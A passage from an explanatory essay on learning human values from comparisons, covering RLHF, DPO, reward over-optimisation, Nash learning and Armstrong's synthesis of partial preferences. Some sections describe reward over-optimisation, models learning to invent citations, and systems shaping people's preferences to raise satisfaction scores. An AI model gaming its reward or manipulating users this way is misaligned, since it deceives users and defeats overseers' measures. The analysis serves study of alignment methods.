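Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness data and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data was a correct sign of a hidden context, in this case which criterion each judge had used.

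The distributions also helped avoid responses that might be very bad. An ordinary model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so for 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The same distributional model ranked the harmful response higher 32% of the time when it used average scores, so the improvement depended on using the bottom of the range.

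Hidden context isn't the only possible cause of disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous forced choices can't separate stable differences between people from random answers or from people having no preference. For example, A would win 60% of comparisons in each of these populations:

| Population | People who change their answer when asked again | People who decline to choose if allowed |
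|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and chooses it 60% of the time | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 40% | 80% |

Asking the same people twice measures the stable disagreement, and allowing them to decline measures how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two together determine both quantities. They tested the method only on simulated answers, and it assumes that a person's second answer depends on her first only through her preferences. This assumption may fail with real people because they can remember their first answers.

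Neither measure would show that 40% of the students have ten times as much at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always select the language model people would like best if its only data are which responses they prefer. It recommends asking how much better one response is than another. Averaging the answers requires a common scale. Lotteries don't provide one, because each student's unit of utility is arbitrary. Money does, but $100 usually matters more to a poorer student. The average in the Pell Grant example therefore depends on both data and an ethical judgment about how to compare people.

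If people's utilities share a common scale, comparisons limit how much average utility a method can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the worst-case ratio between the best available average utility and the average a method achieves. The best possible guarantee is roughly β/2, where β is larger when people choose more reliably. If people would pick the worst response over the best only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6, so the best available average could be a little over twice what the method achieves. More reliable answers weaken the guarantee because they reveal less about the strength of each preference.

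### Beyond the compared pairs

Two score functions can agree on every pair that anyone has compared and disagree about everything else. Suppose Dana has compared thousands of flats, all within 30 minutes of work, and her answers show that she would pay £10 a month to save a minute. These two rules fit equally well:

- Each minute of travel is as bad as £10 of rent.
- Each of the first 30 minutes is as bad as £10 of rent, and each further minute is as bad as £50.

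The program then finds one flat at £1,000 a month, 30 minutes away, and another at £750, 45 minutes away. Under the first rule, their total costs are £1,300 and £1,200, so the farther flat is better. Under the second, they are £1,300 and £1,800, so the nearer flat is better. More comparisons of flats within 30 minutes, however many, would not show which rule is wrong, but a single comparison of these two flats would.

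Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a correct Bradley–Terry model recovers the true preference probabilities, but only for pairs that the data-collection process could have presented. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out a similar limit when people compare texts only within a domain, for example poems with poems and recipes with recipes. Adding 1,000 to every poem's score would leave the fit unchanged but put every poem above every recipe.

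A program can predict preferences about new alternatives only by making assumptions about what they have in common with the old ones. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a reward function is a weighted sum of p known features, as few as p + 1 suitable comparisons that also report the strength of preference can in principle determine it everywhere. According to the paper, it is usually not known whether the weighted sum is correct, and real data sets need many more comparisons. In Dana's case, a program that made this assumption would select the first rule, which could leave her with a 45-minute journey that she hates.

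*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns against treating a learned reward as a measure of welfare, even when the reward produces useful behaviour. The danger increases when a system searches many alternatives for the highest score, because the search favours those whose scores are too high. This is called over-optimisation.

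## Learning human values from comparisons in AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a score to people's comparisons and then trains an AI system to get a high score. The letting program had six flats to choose from, but a language model can write more replies than anyone could list. Almost none of those replies will ever appear in a comparison, so the training depends heavily on how the fitted score extends to new ones.

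### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate or describe in a formula. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long. She could choose the better clip, call them equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them. Three processes ran at the same time:

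1. The system practised the task and learned to earn more of the reward that a neural network predicted.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to the person.
3. The network adjusted its predictions to fit all her answers so far.

The network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's total reward was its score in a Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The predicted probability of any choice was therefore at most 95%.

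With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though the latter had access to the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The system did as well as ordinary learning on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip.

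On one robotics task, human answers worked better than answers computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful hint about how to walk. The answers therefore reflected advice about how to reach the goal as well as the goal itself.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced strange behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The comparisons covered only its early play, and the fitted reward was a poor guide to its better play later. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep making comparisons as the system's behaviour changes.

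### From comparisons to a language model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual version for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good replies. This produces the *reference model*, which writes pairs of replies to a range of prompts. Annotators choose the better reply in each pair, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

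average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the model could learn to give replies unlike any that the annotators saw, or to give the same high-scoring reply every time.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and annotators prefer B in 80% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model puts B's reward ln 4 above A's. The best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

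| β | How often the trained model gives reply B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9996% |

The annotators' answers are the same in every row. If the 20% who chose A have different tastes from the rest, a developer who sets β to 0.1 has decided that this minority will almost never get the reply they prefer.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. If we know how training should change the probabilities, we can recover the rewards:

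reward of a reply = β ln(new probability ÷ reference probability) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant is hard to calculate because it depends on every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

reward of B − reward of A = β [ln(new B ÷ reference B) − ln(new A ÷ reference A)].

In the example with β = 0.5, B rises from 20% to 80% and A falls from 80% to 20%. The right-hand side is ½(ln 4 − ln ¼) = ln 4, the gap implied by the annotators' choices. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) therefore adjusts the language model's probabilities until they predict the comparisons. It doesn't need a separate reward model or new replies from the language model during training.

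Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step gives more weight to a pair when the model's implied rewards rank the replies in the wrong order. The weight is 0.95 if those rewards favour the rejected reply by 3, and 0.05 if they favour the preferred reply by 3. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

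*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023) reports that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, using models with up to six billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to simpler and more stable training.

The simplification causes a problem when each pair appears in the data only once. As with Dana's ten choices out of ten, the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. If reply B won its only comparison with reply A, the best-fitting policy never gives A, whatever the value of β. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, so the result depends on when they stop as well as on the annotators' choices.

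### Who or what supplies the comparisons

Christiano and colleagues needed people to make the comparisons because only people could say what a good backflip looked like. Developers can now also ask a language model to compare two replies. Rafailov and colleagues describe systems in which people write only a set of instructions and a model uses them to compare each pair of replies, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

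AI judges have become common in research. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Asghari, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues all trained models on comparisons supplied by other models. Such experiments need hundreds of thousands of cheap answers, so their use of AI judges doesn't show what companies do with the models they release. People also remain part of the process when the judge is an AI. The judge that Asghari and colleagues used had learned from human feedback, so its answers may repeat errors in its training data, and it can add its own.

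Some tasks need no comparisons because a program can compute the reward directly, by checking the final answer to an arithmetic problem or running tests on a piece of code. These *checkable rewards* avoid annotators' mistakes about correctness, although code can pass every test and still do something its user doesn't want. They also can't measure whether an explanation is clear, whether a joke is in poor taste, or how much detail a frightened patient wants. Those judgments still have to come from people or from a model of what people prefer.

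### What the method takes for granted

Every assumption examined so far has a place in this procedure:

| Assumption | How it enters | What the fitted reward loses |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering | Each reply to a prompt gets a single score | Cycles, and priorities that conflict |
| No incomparability | Annotators have to choose, or the program discards pairs they can't compare | The difference between a tie and a gap |
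| Independent errors | The program multiplies the probabilities of the answers together | The fact that many annotators can share one mistake |
| One annotator | All the answers go into the same fit | Who holds which preference |

Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. A tie was recorded as half a vote for each clip, but incomparable pairs were left out of the data. The network therefore learned nothing from incomparable pairs, whereas Dana's program would have responded to such an answer by leaving the decision to her.

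Mistakes that annotators share can do more damage than random ones. Suppose a reply cites a study that doesn't exist, and nine out of ten annotators prefer it because the citation impresses them and they don't look it up. The fitted reward then favours that reply by odds of 9 to 1. Asking another thousand annotators makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate, and training on that reward teaches the language model to invent citations.

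Pooling the answers also gives more influence to annotators who make more comparisons. Each answer has equal weight in the fit, so an annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who makes 100. A developer could correct for this by reweighting the answers, but would then have to decide whose views the system should represent, which the comparisons don't determine.

### When a higher score means a worse reply

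Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much over-optimisation harms a language model's replies. Asking people to rate enough replies would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the true score with the gold model.

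One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. The other is reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

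Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty on divergence. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the gold score would peak when choosing from about 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

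Part of the problem is that optimisation favours replies that the proxy overrates by chance. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A reply that the proxy puts 4 points above average will then have an expected true score only 2 points above average. But a higher proxy score still means a better reply on average, so random noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score fell. The proxy must also have been systematically wrong about the unusual replies that optimisation found, just as the program was wrong to assume that Dana would mind a 45-minute journey no more per minute than a 30-minute one.

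More comparisons helped only above about 2,000; below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

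DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still suffers from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

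Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all replies is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average improvement can't exceed

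σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. So even a perfect method can only pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ. The formula also suggests that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of M.

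To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the square-root-of-the-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The fit is impressive for a theory that crudely treats two nearly identical replies as having unrelated scores. But the formula levels off and never falls, so it describes the most that the data can support without capturing the damage from optimizing a proxy too far.

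In both of these experiments, the gold model labeled the comparisons and judged the outcome, so its labels were correct by definition, apart from any random noise the experimenters added. Human annotators can be fooled by an invented citation, and the language model then gets worse in ways their labels don't capture. The measured losses probably understate the losses when people supply the comparisons.

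### Doing without some of the assumptions

*Nash learning from human feedback* does not assume that preferences follow a single ordering. It trains a network that takes two replies together and predicts which one people would prefer, rather than scoring each reply separately. Training searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work on learning from comparisons calls such a policy a *von Neumann winner*. If the set of replies is finite and policies can choose among them at random, such a policy always exists.

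Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No scores assigned to the three replies can reproduce this cycle. The von Neumann winner is a random mix that gives A one time in six, B one time in three and C half the time, and it wins exactly 50% of its comparisons with each of them. Randomizing has some appeal as a compromise if the percentages come from a varied population, but if they come from one confused person, it hides the contradiction in her preferences without resolving it.

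The choice of method matters even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier population, where 60% rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores B highest. Nash learning always gives reply A, because A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, even though A is the least favourite reply of the other 40% of people. Dropping the assumption of a single ordering therefore doesn't solve the problem of pooling preferences from people who disagree.

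Other methods keep the scores but allow more kinds of answer. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to data that include ties. A common statistical model of ties adds a number θ, greater than 1, to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + θ e^−(s(A) − s(B))),

with the same formula for B and a tie the rest of the time. If θ is 2 and the scores are equal, each of the three answers has a probability of one third. If A is ahead by ln 4, it wins 67% of the time, loses 11% and ties 22%. A tie then counts as evidence that the scores are close, but the model still has no place for a pair that someone can't compare. The four-answer model by Drago and colleagues does, and the simulations by Flanigan and Si suggest that reports of indecision can speed up learning.

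To represent a population, a developer has to record who gave which answer. If the developer learns a separate reward for each group, they can choose between maximising the average reward, protecting the group that does worst, and giving each group's preferred reply in proportion to the group's size. Under the last rule, if 80% of people prefer reply B, the system gives reply B 80% of the time. Ordinary RLHF does this only when β and the reference model happen to have the right values. A system could ask each user which tone they like, but somebody has to choose between the rules when the question is what to tell everyone during an epidemic.

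### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants, has proposed a different way to infer values from comparisons. He starts with *partial preferences*, which are judgments a person makes within a single mental model while holding everything else fixed. Examples include preferring one painting to another or disliking the thought of embarrassment on stage. Each has a weight for its strength. Armstrong looks for these judgments in a person's thinking instead of her behaviour, which avoids the impossibility result. He acknowledges that calling them her preferences is still a normative assumption.

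People have few such judgments in mind at any given moment. Armstrong's post *one step hypotheticals* therefore considers what a person would think if a short question or event brought a subject to mind. For example, the question might be whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals would have human rights. It must be the first question of its kind within a period such as a week, so that earlier ones can't have changed the person's values. Nobody could run this procedure for every possible question, so an AI system would have to estimate the results.

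A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. Someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random and later find reasons for the answer. Armstrong replied that he expects some of both. The answers will sometimes conflict, depending on timing and wording, but he doesn't expect them to be random, and the pattern of conflicts is informative. Later rationalisation matters less because nobody would ask most of the questions. This answers the worry about changing people, but it's still unclear what the estimates mean when a person has no view about Neanderthals until she hears the question, since the system is then estimating a view that doesn't yet exist.

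Another objection is that preferences can change with circumstances. A person may prefer an apple to an orange today but an orange to an apple tomorrow. The commenter who raised this agreed that making preferences depend on circumstances removes many such contradictions. But he wondered what else the model might leave out if a condition on a choice of fruit is so easy to overlook.

The next step is to combine the partial preferences into one utility function. Armstrong's first method gave every partial preference its own small utility function, which took no account of anything outside that preference, and added these functions together. *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why he gave it up. Suppose someone choosing between five holidays, A to E, has five partial preferences of equal weight. Each adds ½ to the holiday she prefers and subtracts ½ from the other:

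| Holiday | A over B | B over C | A over C | B over D | B over E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +½ | | +½ | | | 1 |
| B | −½ | +½ | | +½ | +½ | 1 |
| C | | −½ | −½ | | | −1 |
| D | | | | −½ | | −½ |
| E | | | | | −½ | −½ |

A and B tie, although she prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. If she also said she preferred B to a sixth holiday, B would move ahead of A, because B gains from appearing in many easy comparisons. Asking her to compare A with D might not help, because she might just combine her preferences for A over B and for B over D.

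The totals also exaggerate the gap between A and C. Her preferences for A over B and B over C put A ahead of C by 1. Adding her preference for A over C increases the gap to 2, even though that preference follows from the other two and has a weight of only 1.

Armstrong replaced addition with a least-squares fit. Each partial preference now sets a target for the gap between two utilities, equal to its weight. The method chooses the utilities that make the total squared error, which he calls energy, as small as possible. For the first three holidays, with every target equal to 1, it minimises

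(1 − gap AB)² + (1 − gap BC)² + (1 − gap AC)².

The gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two gaps, so the three targets can't all be met. The best compromise is a gap of 2/3 between A and B, 2/3 between B and C, and 4/3 between A and C. Each gap misses its target by 1/3. Extra comparisons in which B beats D and E no longer raise B above A, because they only lower D and E.

The fit still produces rankings that the person never gave. If B has a utility of 0, then C has −2/3 while D and E have −1, so C ranks above D even though she has never compared them. C is higher only because the direct comparison with A raises its utility.

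Unequal weights can even reverse a stated preference. Suppose she prefers A to B with weight 1, B to C with weight 4, and A to C with weight 1. These preferences consistently rank the holidays A, B, C. But Armstrong also uses the weights to decide how much each error matters, so the strong preference for B over C dominates the fit and puts B ahead of A by about 0.78. The strengths she gave conflict, because the first two imply that A is far above C while the third puts it only slightly above. A program could prevent the reversal by requiring the utilities to respect any consistent ordering.

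If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all with weight 1, the three utility gaps have to add up to zero, and the best fit makes every utility equal. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the utilities would also be equal if she were indifferent, but the energy is 3 for the cycle and 0 for indifference. A program that discarded the energy would therefore treat her three definite answers as indifference.

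If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of alternatives, the method gives both groups the same average utility. When a commenter asked why, Armstrong replied that there is no information to distinguish the groups, and that a preference that does distinguish them can be added. A comment on an earlier version of the method shows why this added preference matters. Suppose someone thinks that more friendship is better when everybody has enough to eat, and that a social safety net is better when people live in extreme poverty. These preferences concern separate sets of situations, so without a further preference connecting them, the method would rate plenty and poverty equally on average.

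Armstrong found a milder version of this problem in his example of a robot that sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Intuitively, the values should have fallen from 0 to −4 as one object moved along the belt and out of the room. Because the robot had never compared being on the belt with being anywhere else, the method centred the values on zero, and the object had positive utility just for being on the belt.

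He corrects results like this partly by using *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who wants to be more generous would give extra weight to her generous preferences, and the sorting robot had a meta-preference that removed the belt values. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the full proposal starts at the highest level of meta-preferences and works down, updating the procedure at each level. The result is a single utility function, which Armstrong favours because he expects it to stay stable if an AI system modifies itself.

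One critic asked how machine learning could extend a preference for "positive conscious experiences" to every physical system when nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that current techniques couldn't do this, but thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step, connecting the concepts in a person's head to the world. Another critic accepted the need for some formal way to combine preferences but wasn't convinced that it should produce a utility function. This doubt seems well founded, because least squares always produces a complete ranking, including for alternatives like Dana's balcony and garden, and the final numbers don't show which parts of the ranking came from her.

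### Are preferences the wrong foundation?

Armstrong and the developers of RLHF disagree about how to find a person's preferences, but both then try to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that aim. They attribute four claims to the *preferentist* approach:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- An AI system serves one person well by satisfying her preferences.
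- It serves many people well by satisfying their combined preferences.

Their central objection is that a preference doesn't include the reason for it, as with Miriam's flu vaccination. Someone may prefer a reply because it is honest, kind or short, and those reasons lead to different choices in new situations. Concepts such as honesty and helpfulness also have a structure that a list of features can't easily capture. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

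They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Dana would first evaluate each flat separately for cost, quiet and outdoor space. She would then weigh these values against one another as far as she could, leaving some pairs unranked. Finally, she would make a choice, which is the only stage that RLHF data includes. A reward for each separate moment also can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the description of that moment includes the promise.

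Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction instead of merely revealing them. If so, a system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences can succeed by teaching people to want whatever it supplies. A high satisfaction score would not show whether the system had done this or had respected what people wanted before.

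Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, and have the people affected agree on those standards. A good tutor, for example, doesn't write a student's essay for her, even if she might prefer that. The researchers would keep learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values on a single scale.

The best defence of using preferences is that comparisons can be good evidence about values that nobody can state, even if preferences are not the foundation of value. Few people could write down what makes an explanation clear, but many can recognise the clearer of two. Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their numerical scores. Because a comparison doesn't require a reason, people who would never agree on a theory of ethics can still agree that one reply is better than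 another. A developer who replaces these comparisons with a list of values has to choose what goes on the list, and may end up imposing the developer's own values.

Utility functions also have a practical defence, part of which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. A complete list of a person's comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance in new situations. Utility functions are useful because they are compact, and any replacement must be too. The alternatives they recommend include conditional preference networks and sets of several utilities, which keep more of the structure of preferences but still represent preferences.

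This defence supports using comparisons as evidence, but it doesn't justify training a powerful system to maximise one fitted score. The experiments on over-optimisation are a reason to avoid that, even for someone who thinks only preferences matter. Comparisons would still be needed if people agreed on standards. "A good tutor helps students to think for themselves" doesn't determine how large a hint to give, so somebody would have to judge which of two replies better fits the standard. Asking that is better than asking "Which do you prefer?" because annotators know what to judge, but their answers can still contain cycles, gaps and shared mistakes.
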